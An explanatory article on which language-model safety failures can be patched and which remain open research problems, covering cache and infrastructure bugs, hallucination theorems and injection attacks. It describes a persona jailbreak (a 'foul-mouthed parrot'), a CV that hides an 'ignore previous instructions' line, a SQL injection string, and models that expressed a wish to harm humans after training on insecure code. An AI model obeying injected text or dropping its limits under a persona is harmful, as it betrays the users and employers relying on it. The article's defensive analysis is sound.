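# Which language model safety problems are open research questions rather than bugs that can be patched

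## What makes a fault patchable, and what makes it an open research problem

A language model is a neural network that a developer trains to predict text and then adapts to answer questions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Some of their failures are ordinary software defects that an engineer can fix by changing a faulty line of code or setting. Other failures have persisted despite years of attempted fixes. Chatbots still state falsehoods with confidence, and people still get around the models' safety training, sometimes just by asking the chatbot to play an unscrupulous character.

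An identified fault is patchable if a specific change to code, configuration, instructions, filters or training data can remove it. A failure is an open research problem if no known method removes the whole class of cases without unacceptable drawbacks. Users often cannot tell the two apart, because both may appear as a bad answer and distinguishing them takes some knowledge of how developers build these systems.

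### How developers build a language model, and where they can intervene

Programmers write the instructions that conventional software follows. A language model's behaviour comes mostly from its weights, often billions of numbers that set how strongly the units of the network act on one another. Nobody writes these by hand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the training algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes, and the resulting patterns come from the data. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes such systems as "grown" for the same reason. Nobody can yet read a whole set of weights the way a programmer can read a suspect line of code.

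Developers first gather text from the internet and elsewhere, then remove duplicates and some harmful material, which gives them their first chance to influence what the model will do. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across all this text, and the result is called the base model. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published every stage of one such effort in *Olmo 3*. Their base models learned from up to 5.9 trillion tokens. For the larger model, pretraining and its extensions took about 47 days on as many as 1,024 specialised chips, and post-training took about nine more days. They estimate that the whole run cost $2.75 million. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that a leading commercial system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch, so developers have good reason to avoid any fix that means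 repeating pretraining.

A base model continues whatever text it receives. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how a developer can use a base model as a rough assistant by laying out the input as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, so that the model writes the assistant's next lines. Post-training then changes the weights so that those lines suit the developer better. The model learns to imitate example answers in supervised fine-tuning, and gets rewards for good answers and penalties for bad ones in reinforcement learning. For the first ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) had human trainers write conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. Trainers then ranked alternative answers, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a separate reward model, whose scores steered further training. Safety training is the part of post-training meant to make the model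 decline harmful requests and behave as its developer intends.

Developers take these steps in different orders. *Represented but misread* (2026) studies six base models from four developers, all with weights that anyone can download. For three of them, the developers released a copy after each stage. OLMo 2 was trained on supervised examples, then on pairs of better and worse answers, then with reinforcement learning. Apertus had reinforcement learning before the paired answers, and a further alignment stage at the end. The OLMo 3 developers made three separate lines from one base model, and one line skipped the supervised examples. These intermediate copies let outsiders see at which stage a fault appeared. The public has little such information about most of the leading commercial models.

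Developers can also intervene outside the model, because users deal with a product built around it. GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. One place to intervene is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the product places before the user's words. Others are input and output filters, which are separate programs that screen what enters and leaves the model. OpenAI used such a filter at ChatGPT's launch and expected it to miss some unsafe content and flag some harmless content. The remaining software routes requests to servers, stores account data, picks each token from the probabilities that the model computes, and runs tools such as web search.

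The effects of some of these changes are much easier to predict than others. An engineer who corrects a routing rule knows which requests will go where. A new sentence in the system prompt takes a minute to write, but it only adds text to the input and may change the answer less than the developer hoped. Training can affect behavior well beyond its subject. Marks and colleagues describe experiments in which models trained to write insecure code then expressed a desire to harm humans. Other researchers prevented this wider effect by rewording the training prompts to ask openly for insecure code. So a fault in the weights can have a fix, but finding this one took experiments. Marks and colleagues suggest that the original examples had implied something about the assistant's character, but this explanation is still a theory.

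### Four failures, with an example of each

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. In an example from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday of their colleague Adam Tauman Kalai, and it gave three different dates, all wrong. It also got the title of his doctoral dissertation wrong.

Factual unreliability is the wider tendency to give wrong, outdated or unsupported answers, whatever the cause. Suppose a model has no web search and its training data end in the spring. If someone asks in the autumn who holds a chess title that changed hands in the summer, the model may name the old champion. Its answer is outdated, not invented. OpenAI lists this limit on a help page, offers search as a remedy, and warns users that the model can be confident when it is wrong. Accuracy can also depend on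 how a question is worded. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it reported that the model could claim not to know an answer, then answer correctly after the question was slightly rephrased.

A persona is a character, with its own manner and values, that a model takes on in its text. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate the many real and fictional people in its data. Marks and colleagues treat the trained assistant as one of these personas, refined by post-training, but they are unsure how complete this account is. It would help explain why a Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a blazer and tie. In persona-based circumvention, someone exploits a model's ability to change personas, getting it to drop its trained limits by having it speak as another character. For example, a model trained not to swear might do so when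 a user asks it to play a foul-mouthed parrot. Persona-based circumvention is one form of jailbreak, which is any input that makes a model do what its safety training should prevent.

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model wrongly treats as an instruction. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* describes a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate has hidden a sentence in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview. If the model complies, it has followed an instruction in text it should only have assessed.

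### Three tests of a patchable fault

A fault is patchable to the extent that an engineer can find its cause, make a fix that also covers unseen cases of the same kind, and check that it does.

Locating the cause means finding something specific enough to change. "The model learned this from the internet" is true of many failures but too general for an engineer to act on.

A patch repairs a fault only if it covers the whole class of inputs that cause it, not just the reported example. A developer who hears about the swearing parrot can train the model to refuse requests involving parrots, but if a ship's cook then works as well as the parrot did, the fault remains. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this pattern for harmful requests in general: attacks have become more difficult, but users can still sometimes succeed by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps.

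Correct behaviour is easiest to check when it can be described exactly. For example, a program can verify that a web page shows only the account holder's own data. It is harder to check that a chatbot says nothing false, because that requirement covers every subject in every wording, and nobody can list all the inputs. A chatbot may pass a thousand test questions only because the testers did not think of one it would fail.

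Under these tests, whether a safety problem is patchable is a matter of degree, and the answer can change as methods improve, although researchers sometimes divide problems into tractable and fundamental ones. The Second Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by Yoshua Bengio, found that the success rates of prompt-injection attacks had fallen over time. It also describes layering safeguards across training, deployment and monitoring, so that one catches what another misses. This can make a failure acceptably rare for some uses without removing its cause. The judgement also depends on how useful the model remains after the fix, since a model that answered "I don't know" to every question would never hallucinate but would be useless.

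### The ChatGPT data exposure of March 2023

On 20 March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see the titles of other people's conversations. The company explained the fault a few days later in *March 20 ChatGPT outage*.

OpenAI cached user information in Redis, a fast temporary store, so that its server didn't have to query the main database for every request. The server communicated with Redis through an open-source library called redis-py, using a shared pool of connections. Each connection worked like a pair of queues. The server put a request into one queue, took the response out of the other, and returned the connection to the pool. If the server cancelled a request after sending it but before reading the response, the response stayed in the connection. The next request to use that connection, possibly for a different user, could then receive it.

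Usually the mismatch produced an error and the user had to try again. But sometimes the leftover data matched the type that the new request expected, and the server accepted it. At 1 a.m. Pacific time that Monday, OpenAI had introduced a change that caused a spike in cancelled requests, which made the rare fault common enough to notice. Besides conversation titles, the fault may have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window: names, email and payment addresses, card types and expiry dates, and the last four digits of card numbers. OpenAI believed that extremely few people had their data actually seen by someone else.

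The cause was easy to state once engineers had found it, but covering every case took longer. According to the engineer's blog selfboot (2023), the library's repair took many discussions and several attempts. In a comment under flyingpenguin's *Privacy Violations Shutdown OpenAI ChatGPT and Beg Investigation*, a reader pointed out that an early fix was incomplete. The fault was still reproducible in version 4.5.3 of the library, and it affected all commands, where an earlier report had dealt with only one type. A blog comment is thin evidence, but this one agrees with selfboot's account. Repairs to ordinary software typically come to cover more cases in this way, with somebody stating the fault more generally and the maintainers widening the repair to match.

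OpenAI also added a check that data returned from the cache match the user who requested them. The check rejects any mismatch, so it works even if nobody understands every way a connection can go wrong, and it would also catch mix-ups with other causes. The company then used a program to search its logs and confirm that messages were available only to the right users.

### The faults that degraded Claude in August and September 2025

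Anthropic had a harder time finding the cause when users complained in the late summer of 2025 that Claude's answers had got worse. It serves Claude on three kinds of hardware, and three faults overlapped, so users' reports contradicted one another. Anthropic eventually traced all three faults to its infrastructure, as it explained in *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

One was a routing error. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for longer inputs, of up to a million tokens. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made this worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. The system tended to keep a user on the same server from one message to the next, so some people got degraded answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. Anthropic deployed a corrected routing rule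 on 4 September.

On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured its TPU servers (TPUs are Google's AI chips), and the software occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong. A question in English could produce an answer with Thai characters in the middle. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September and added a test for unexpected characters.

The last fault affected how the software chose the next token. Claude's models are too large for one chip, so the software coordinates probability calculations across many. Some of these calculations ran at 16-bit precision and others at 32-bit, so they sometimes gave different results for which token was most probable, and sometimes that token was dropped from consideration entirely. Anthropic saw this happen in December 2024 and wrote a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers rewrote the code to fix the precision problem and removed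 the workaround, believing they had dealt with the root cause. But the workaround had also been masking a second bug, in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. With certain batch sizes and model configurations, this method returned completely wrong results. Whether the bug appeared also depended on unrelated factors, including whether debugging tools were switched on.

Here too the engineers could find something to change. They wrote a short program that reproduced the bug in the approximate method, and the same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. They replaced the approximation with an exact calculation, which removes the faulty step for every batch size, not only those that had caused trouble. However, Anthropic concedes that its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. It has since developed evaluations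 that better distinguish working versions from broken ones. Its engineers never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 and reversed the change there as a precaution. Anthropic's status record, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the incident as resolved on 17 September.

For weeks these faults looked like random deterioration, and a user might well have blamed them on the mysterious nature of language models. Erratic symptoms are therefore poor evidence that a problem is fundamental. Anthropic had used the approximation because the exact calculation was too slow, but found during the investigation that the slowdown was now small enough to accept. So a fix that is too slow to use now may become practical later.

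All of these bugs, ChatGPT's included, lay in code and configuration that people had written. None lay in a model's weights.

### SQL injection and prompt injection

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older serious fault with a known cure, closely enough to mislead security engineers. SQL is a language for querying databases. A carelessly written website might paste whatever a visitor types in the user name box into a query, such as `SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'tom'`. If a visitor types `tom' or '1'='1`, the quotation mark after "tom" closes the name early, and the database interprets the rest as part of the query. The query now selects every row where the name is tom or 1 equals 1. Since 1 always equals 1, the database returns every balance in the table.

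One defence is to find dangerous characters in the input and neutralise them. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a standard guide for programmers, strongly discourages relying on this because it isn't guaranteed to stop every attack. It recommends parameterised queries instead. The programmer first defines the whole query, with a placeholder for the name, and then passes in the visitor's text separately as a value, which cannot change the query's structure. If the visitor enters `tom' or '1'='1`, the database looks for a user with literally that name and finds no match. Some parts of a query, such as table names, cannot take a placeholder. For these, OWASP recommends a list of permitted values or a redesign.

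With this method a programmer does not need to foresee the attacks, because whatever the visitor types is handled as data, including tricks that no one has thought of yet. The technical problem is therefore solved, but some manufacturers have not applied the solution. In a joint alert with the FBI, CISA (2024), the US cybersecurity agency, complained that manufacturers were still shipping products with this defect after two decades of published warnings and effective remedies.

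The technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, named only as David C, argued in December 2025 that prompt injection has no equivalent fix. The recruiter's software joins the instruction ("score whether this CV meets our requirements") and the text of the CV into a single input and breaks it into tokens. The model computes the most probable next token from all of them together, including those in the candidate's hidden sentence. Developers can put labels around the CV to mark it as data, but the labels are also tokens, and the model has only a learned tendency to treat the labelled text as data. Nothing in this process works like the placeholder, which lets the form of the query be fixed before the data arrive.

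Developers have tried other ways to separate instructions from data. They train models to prioritize genuine instructions, mark untrusted text, and run detectors for known attacks. David C thinks these methods reduce the risk, but he is wary of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can endlessly reword the same order. He suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In a classical confused-deputy attack, a program with high privileges performs an action for someone who lacks them, and engineers know how to prevent that. With a language model, he thinks they can only limit the damage, by using ordinary code to restrict what the system can do. One rule he finds attractive is that a model processing a stranger's text should have no more privileges than the stranger. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* adds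 that the person who proposed this rule acknowledged how heavily it would limit AI agents, which carry out tasks for users. A web browser with a built-in model, such as OpenAI's Atlas, would be of little use if it lost its privileges on every page written by a stranger.

Prompt injection is thus an awkward case for the test about causes. Engineers know in general terms why it happens, and they can explain the mechanism as clearly as OpenAI explained its cache. But there is no part they can replace to fix it without giving up the flexibility that makes the model useful. This argument concerns current language models and might not apply to a future design that carries instructions and data separately. The lack of a built-in line between the two also doesn't settle how reliable a learned one could become. David C claims only "a good chance" that developers will never properly mitigate prompt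 injection in the way they did SQL injection.

### OpenAI's three reasons in November 2022

OpenAI reported the same difficulty with false answers in ChatGPT's launch post of 30 November 2022, which listed the model's limitations. The company attributed the model's wordiness at least partly to human trainers, who had preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. But it called fixing plausible but incorrect answers "challenging" and gave three reasons why.

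The first was that reinforcement learning had no source of truth. The rewards came from a model of human rankings, and a trainer who does not know a fact may well rank a convincing false answer above a hesitant correct one. This has partly changed, because developers now use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards for tasks such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the result. But a program cannot check an answer about an obscure person's birthday unless somebody has already looked up the date.

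Another reason OpenAI gave for the difficulty of fixing false answers was that training a model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. Because a correction could suppress true answers along with false ones, the developer had to decide how many good answers to give up for each bad one avoided. The cache patch required no such trade-off, since it did not make it harder for users to retrieve their own data.

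OpenAI's remaining reason was that supervised training, in which the model imitates answers that people have written, can mislead the model. The right answer depends on what information the model has, but the people who write the examples go by their own knowledge. Suppose a trainer knows a person's birthday and writes the date into an example answer. If the model has no information about that person, the example teaches it to guess a specific date. If the trainer does not know the date and writes "I don't know", but the model has the information, the example teaches it to withhold a correct answer. To write the right example, the trainer would need to know which facts the model already has, and a person who sees only the model's text has no direct way to find out.

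## Proofs about false statements: what is unavoidable and what is not

OpenAI drew its three reasons from experience with ChatGPT. Since then, researchers have tried to prove which false statements a language model must make, however well its developers build it. Each theorem applies only to systems that meet its assumptions, and a developer may be able to build a system that does not. The theorems are easy to overstate. *Scientific American* ran a 2024 article headlined "AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating", and some technical papers make equally strong claims.

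The proofs closest to real training practice are in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a September 2025 preprint by Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech. *Nature* published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). The preprint explains why a base model makes false statements even if its training data contain none. It then gives a separate argument, based on how developers test models, for why such statements survive post-training.

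### Why a base model errs even with perfect data

Every plausible text on a given subject belongs either to V, the set of valid texts, or to E, the set of errors. The sets contain |V| and |E| texts. For hallucination, an error is any text with at least one plausible falsehood, and "I don't know" counts as valid. Kalai and his co-authors assume that the training data contain only valid texts. This assumption favors the model, since real training data contain many mistakes.

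A base model gives every text some probability of being its output. The probabilities of all the errors add up to err, the share of the model's output that is wrong.

The preprint compares writing with a job that looks easier, called Is-It-Valid: given a text, decide whether it is valid or an error. Half the test items come from the same source as the training data, so they are valid. The other half are errors picked at random from E. Any language model can serve as the judge. If it gives a text a probability above 1/|E|, that counts as a verdict of "valid", and anything else counts as "error". The share of wrong verdicts is err_iiv, which would be 50% for someone tossing a coin. The two jobs are linked by this bound:

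err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The fraction |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E| make up one share of the model's output and another share of the text that the training data come from, and δ (delta) is the difference between these shares. It is a weak measure of calibration, the agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gave a 30% chance of rain.

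The proof is short. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts a tenth of all errors. Each of those has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model must produce them at least a tenth of the time. Suppose the judge also wrongly rejects 30% of the valid test items. Then texts that the judge rejects make up 30% of the model's output, give or take δ. At most |V|/|E| of the model's output can be valid texts that the judge rejects, because there are only |V| valid texts and each rejected one has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of the rejected output must be errors. Adding the two kinds of error shows that at least 40% of the model's output is wrong, minus δ and |V|/|E|. The judge's error rate is only 20%, because each kind of mistake can happen on only half of the test items, which explains the factor of 2.

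One example is a person whose birthday the model has never seen, leaving aside "I don't know" as an answer for now. Of the 365 possible dates, 364 are wrong. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, which makes err_iiv 50%. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. By the bound, the model's error rate must be at least 100% − 1/364, or 99.73%. Its actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.73%.

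Now suppose that the training text always states a date, but the model always answers "I don't know" and so makes no errors. The judge still rejects the true date, so err_iiv is still 50%. But "I don't know", the only answer above the threshold, makes up all of the model's output and none of the training text, so δ is 100% and the bound falls below zero. A model can therefore avoid errors on unknown facts, but only by departing from the text it learned to imitate.

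Pretraining works against that departure. Its penalty, called cross-entropy, is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives each training text. Suppose the texts above the threshold make up 70% of the model's output but 60% of the training text. Training can then lower the penalty by scaling the probabilities of all those texts down by a common factor and raising the others to compensate. The slope of the penalty with respect to that factor has a magnitude of exactly δ. So while δ is above zero, training can reduce the penalty through this adjustment, provided the network is flexible enough to make it.

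OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 provide some evidence that this happens. They show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning. But the charts come from a multiple-choice exam, while the theorem concerns freely written text.

### Facts that the training data mention once

The bound matters most where the Is-It-Valid task is hard. Spelling is easy to judge because its patterns recur throughout the data, but birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one person's birthday from other people's.

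Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already studied arbitrary facts of this kind. One of their examples is a sentence about Alexa Wilkins having a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A good text predictor should treat "sandwich" as a likely word after "tuna", since people write such sentences. But if the same predictor writes its own sentences about who ate what and where, nearly all will be false.

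How often this happens depends on how much the training data leave out, which nobody can observe directly. Kalai and Vempala estimate it with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 8 of them belong to species she has seen only once. Then the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 8%. In the same way, the share of facts that appear exactly once in a sample is an estimate of the chance that the next fact will be new.

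Their theorem left out prompts and the option of saying "I don't know". The 2025 preprint adds both. It assumes that each question has one correct answer, picked at random and independently of all the others, and that the training data sometimes give this answer and sometimes say "I don't know". The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the data answer exactly once, divided by N, the number of training examples. For any training algorithm, with a probability of at least 99%:

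err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the data contain one billion statements of birthdays, and 20% of them concern people whose birthdays appear only once. There are 364 wrong dates for each person, so the term 2/|E| is 0.55%. The next term is 159.3 divided by 31,623, or 0.50%. At least 18.9% of the model's answers about birthdays will be wrong, minus δ. With smaller data sets, the guarantee shrinks quickly:

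| Statements (N) | Singleton rate | 2/\|E\| | Finite-sample term | Minimum error rate, before subtracting δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20% | 0.55% | 0.50% | 18.9% |
| 1 million | 20% | 0.55% | 11.79% | 7.7% |
| 100,000 | 20% | 0.55% | 32.91% | none |

The lower bound is weaker for small samples because they are a poor guide to what is missing, and the finite-sample term allows for bad luck in the sample. It does not show that models with less data are more truthful. The preprint also describes a calibrated training method whose error rate, with one million statements, is almost certainly no higher than 21.2%, so the true rate for that method could be anywhere between 7.7% and 21.2%. With a billion statements, the range narrows to between 18.9% and 20.0%, which makes the singleton rate a good estimate of the error rate. The 20% singleton rate used here is an illustration, not a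 measurement of any real data set.

The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* shows why no algorithm can do better. A trained model cannot depend on a birthday that was absent from its data, so we can treat the true date as if it were drawn at random after training. The judge will then be wrong half the time on average, whatever its verdicts on that person's possible birthdays. This argument does not depend on the network's design or size, so overcoming the limit requires new information rather than a better network.

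The method behind the upper figures also shows why adding more "I don't know" answers to the training data is not enough. It memorises every answer it has seen. On an unseen question, it abstains (answers "I don't know") at the rate found in the data, and otherwise picks a date at random. It therefore still guesses, even when the data is error-free and includes abstentions. Kalai and colleagues point out that one might have expected such data to cure most hallucination.

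More data may not help either. Kalai and Vempala address the objection that hardly anything appears only once on the whole web. They reply that developers remove duplicates, that many public notes record unremarkable facts found nowhere else, and that in many kinds of data, the fraction of items that appear once stays constant as the collection grows. A bigger collection repeats some of these facts but also mentions new ones for the first time.

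The theorem accounts for far fewer errors than people sometimes suppose. Chatbots are notorious for inventing titles of books and articles, but Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why a model must do this, because a real publication usually appears many times, in catalogues, CVs and other people's references. They also see no statistical reason for arithmetic errors, since arithmetic follows rules. Such mistakes must have other causes, such as too little capacity in the network, and better designs or training might remove them.

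Kalai and his co-authors asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as single letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D. Developers can address the cause of this kind of failure, though the remedy here was a different model rather than a small patch.

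### A system that abstains need not err

Kalai and his co-authors reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable. One heading in the preprint reads "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models". As a counterexample, they describe a system that never hallucinates but would have little practical value. It uses a calculator and a database of questions and answers to give the chemical symbol for gold or work out 3 + 8, and it says "I don't know" to everything else.

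Even among base models, the result covers only those that fit the training distribution well, from a realistic amount of data, in areas where facts follow no pattern. A model that recited random training documents would make no errors if the documents had none. Neither would a perfect copy of the distribution behind the training data, but learning one would take an impossibly large amount of data. Kalai and Vempala also warned against reading their theorem as proof that hallucination is inevitable, noting that developers were already using post-training to reduce it, although this made models somewhat less calibrated.

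A model can have a large δ and still be what a user would call well calibrated in the ordinary sense, confident only when it has reason to be. For example, a model that says "I don't know" whenever it hasn't learned someone's birthday has a large δ because it no longer matches its training text, where people who write about birthdays usually state them.

The theorem therefore leaves developers with a practical problem that OpenAI described in 2022: how to make a model more cautious without making it decline questions it can answer correctly. The theorem neither rules out a good solution nor provides one. Developers can also give the model the missing information, for example through web search, but search won't help with facts that are not online, such as some people's birthdays.

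### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain, but according to the preprint, the usual way of grading models discourages it. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". Guessing therefore scores higher on average than abstaining whenever the guess has some chance of being right. A random guess at a birthday, for example, scores an average of 1/365 of a point.

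The preprint checked ten popular tests. Nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model score answers from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" might still score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

Hallucination is harder to suppress than the habit of beginning too many answers with "Certainly", which the preprint mentions as a contrast. A developer can write one test for that habit and train it away, because the opening word hardly affects scores on other tests. But a model that guesses less will score worse on most of the tests that developers use to compare models.

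The authors would rather change the mainstream tests than add a few more special ones for hallucination. They suggest that each question state a confidence target t and a matching penalty for mistakes. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. If an answer has a probability c of being right, its expected score is

c − (1 − c) · L

The penalty L should make answering and abstaining equally good when c equals the target t. Setting t − (1 − t) · L to zero gives L = t/(1 − t). With this penalty, an answer gains points on average when c is above t and loses them when c is below it.

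Suppose a model is 60% likely to be right. At t = 0.5 the penalty is 0.5/0.5, or 1 point. The expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2, so the model should answer. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. The expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain.

The preprint mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, while the *Nature* version uses the correct value, 3. With a penalty of 2, answering gains points on average if the model is more than two-thirds sure. An answer with a 70% chance of being right would gain 0.1 points on average, whereas with a penalty of 3 it would lose 0.2.

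The result about guessing is proven only for a test-taker that maximises its expected score. Whether grading explains much of the hallucination in real chatbots is an empirical question. Kalai and colleagues argue that scores influence a model at every stage, because developers use them to choose data, network designs and training methods. This is plausible but not a theorem, and developers can give more weight to hallucination tests.

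The formula also assumes that a model can estimate its own chance of being right. A model that is right 60% of the time but behaves as if it were 90% sure would keep answering at t = 0.75 and lose an average of 0.6 points per question. The penalties would reveal this overconfidence, but developers would still have to find a way to correct it. Kalai and colleagues have since tested four commercial models with the grading rules stated.

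There is also no single right value of t. A made-up expansion of an acronym does little harm, whereas a made-up weight limit for a lift could kill someone. The paper calls it impractical to match every penalty to the harm a mistake might do, and proposes stating the target openly even if the number is somewhat arbitrary. Web search does not remove the need for such rules, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess whenever a search finds nothing.

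### The argument from computability

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make a much more sweeping claim in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They set aside probability and training data and ask whether any computer program could answer every question correctly. In their formal world, a function f assigns exactly one correct answer to each question. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it answers at least one question differently from f.

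Their proof uses diagonalisation, a method Georg Cantor invented in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. All models are put in a numbered list, with each stage of training counted as a separate model, and all questions are put in another. The function f, which gives the correct answer to each question, is then defined so that its answer to question 0 differs from model 0's, its answer to question 1 differs from model 1's, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong about at least one question. To make every model wrong about infinitely many questions, f can instead be defined so that the correct answer to each question differs from the answers of all models numbered up to and including that question's number. For example, the correct answer to question 10 differs from the answers of models 0 to 10. Model 3 is then wrong about question 3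 and every question after it.

The list can include every model that runs within the time limits typical of today's systems. For any other computable model, the argument works with a list containing only that model. This holds however the network is built and however much data it was trained on. Adding a second language model to check the first one's answers does not help, because the pair is also a program.

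Xu and colleagues correctly prove that every model is wrong in some possible world, but it does not follow that real chatbots must hallucinate. They construct this world by defining the true answer as something other than the model's answer. They then argue that the result applies to real chatbots because the formal world is part of the real one. But real facts, such as the date of Kalai's birthday, do not depend on what a chatbot answers. The theorem also does not explain mistakes about birthdays. Looking up a date takes almost no computation, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not cover hallucinations on problems within a model's computing ability.

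They also concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that the theorem does not apply to a model that gets information about f from outside its training examples, for instance from a database.

Their argument is more useful for problems that really need a lot of computation. Suppose a user asks for every string of 50 letters made up of As and Bs. There are about 1.1 quadrillion of them, so no chatbot can write them all out, and any list it presents as complete will be false. But it could instead answer truthfully that the list is too long.

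Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, argue that failing on infinitely many questions need not be a practical problem. A model that failed on every question longer than a million characters, and on no others, would fail on infinitely many questions, but hardly any user would notice. They prove that even when a model must fail on infinitely many questions, the probability of failure can always be made as small as one likes, given enough good training data, a suitable algorithm and some prior knowledge of how long the questions will be.

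This more hopeful theorem is also some way from practice. It assumes nothing about the structure of language or facts, so "enough" data can mean an enormous amount. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters. Real questions are far fewer and highly structured, which is why models manage with less data, but the theorem does not show how much less they need. It does establish that where hallucination is a practical problem, the diagonal argument does not explain it. Suzuki and colleagues would look for the cause in the data or the algorithm instead.

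Strong versions of the claim still appear. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, conclude that hallucination-free language models are "mathematically impossible". They repeat the diagonal argument and add one based on the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will eventually stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs, so a model that answers "yes" or "no" to every such question will be wrong infinitely often.

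But the model in this theorem can give only those two answers. If it can also answer "I can't tell", the proof no longer shows that it must state a falsehood. It is fair to call such a refusal a sign of incompleteness, as Mohsin and colleagues do, but it isn't a false statement.

Their printed proof of infinitely many diagonal failures also contains a slip. The model to contradict on question k is chosen by the remainder when k is divided by k + 1, which is always k, so the construction guarantees only one failure for each model on the list. The construction by Xu and colleagues does give infinitely many, so the result still holds.

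### Avoiding false output and covering all the true output

The popular claim is better supported by a different line of work, on what a model loses if it never says anything false. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) treats generation as a game. An adversary secretly picks a "language", meaning an infinite set of valid strings, from a possibly infinite list of candidates. It then reveals the strings in the set one at a time. After each one, the algorithm must produce a new string, without being told whether it is valid. The algorithm succeeds if, from some point on, every string it produces is valid.

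They prove that one algorithm can do this for every countable list of candidates. This is surprising because Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown decades earlier that it is usually impossible to work out which language the adversary picked.

An example with integers shows how both can be true. Suppose the secret set is either all the integers or all the integers from some starting point upwards, such as −5, −4, −3 and so on. The algorithm has seen several numbers, and the lowest is −5. It can always safely name a number higher than any it has seen, but it could be wrong if it names −6, because it cannot tell whether −6 belongs to the set. If it never goes below the lowest number seen, it is never wrong, but when the set is all the integers it always leaves out infinitely many valid ones.

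Kleinberg and Mullainathan noticed the same tension in their general algorithm. Early on, its output is too broad and includes invalid strings, which resembles hallucination. Later it stays valid by drawing on a smaller and smaller part of the language. This resembles mode collapse, in which a model produces only a narrow range of outputs. They left open whether an algorithm could avoid both.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, showed that for most interesting lists of candidate languages, a generator cannot have both consistency and breadth. A generator is consistent if, as its training sample grows, the chance that it can produce an invalid string or repeat one from the sample shrinks to zero. It has breadth if the chance that it can produce every unseen valid string rises to one. The result applies to generators that write one token at a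 time, as language models do, and to any list for which Gold and Angluin's task of identifying the language from examples is impossible. A generator with both properties would completely describe the language, so one could find out which language the adversary had picked by checking which strings the generator could produce.

The proof did not at first cover every possible program. Moses Charikar and Chirag Pabbaraju addressed this open question in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), and Kalavasis and colleagues credit them with an example in which no generator of any kind can succeed.

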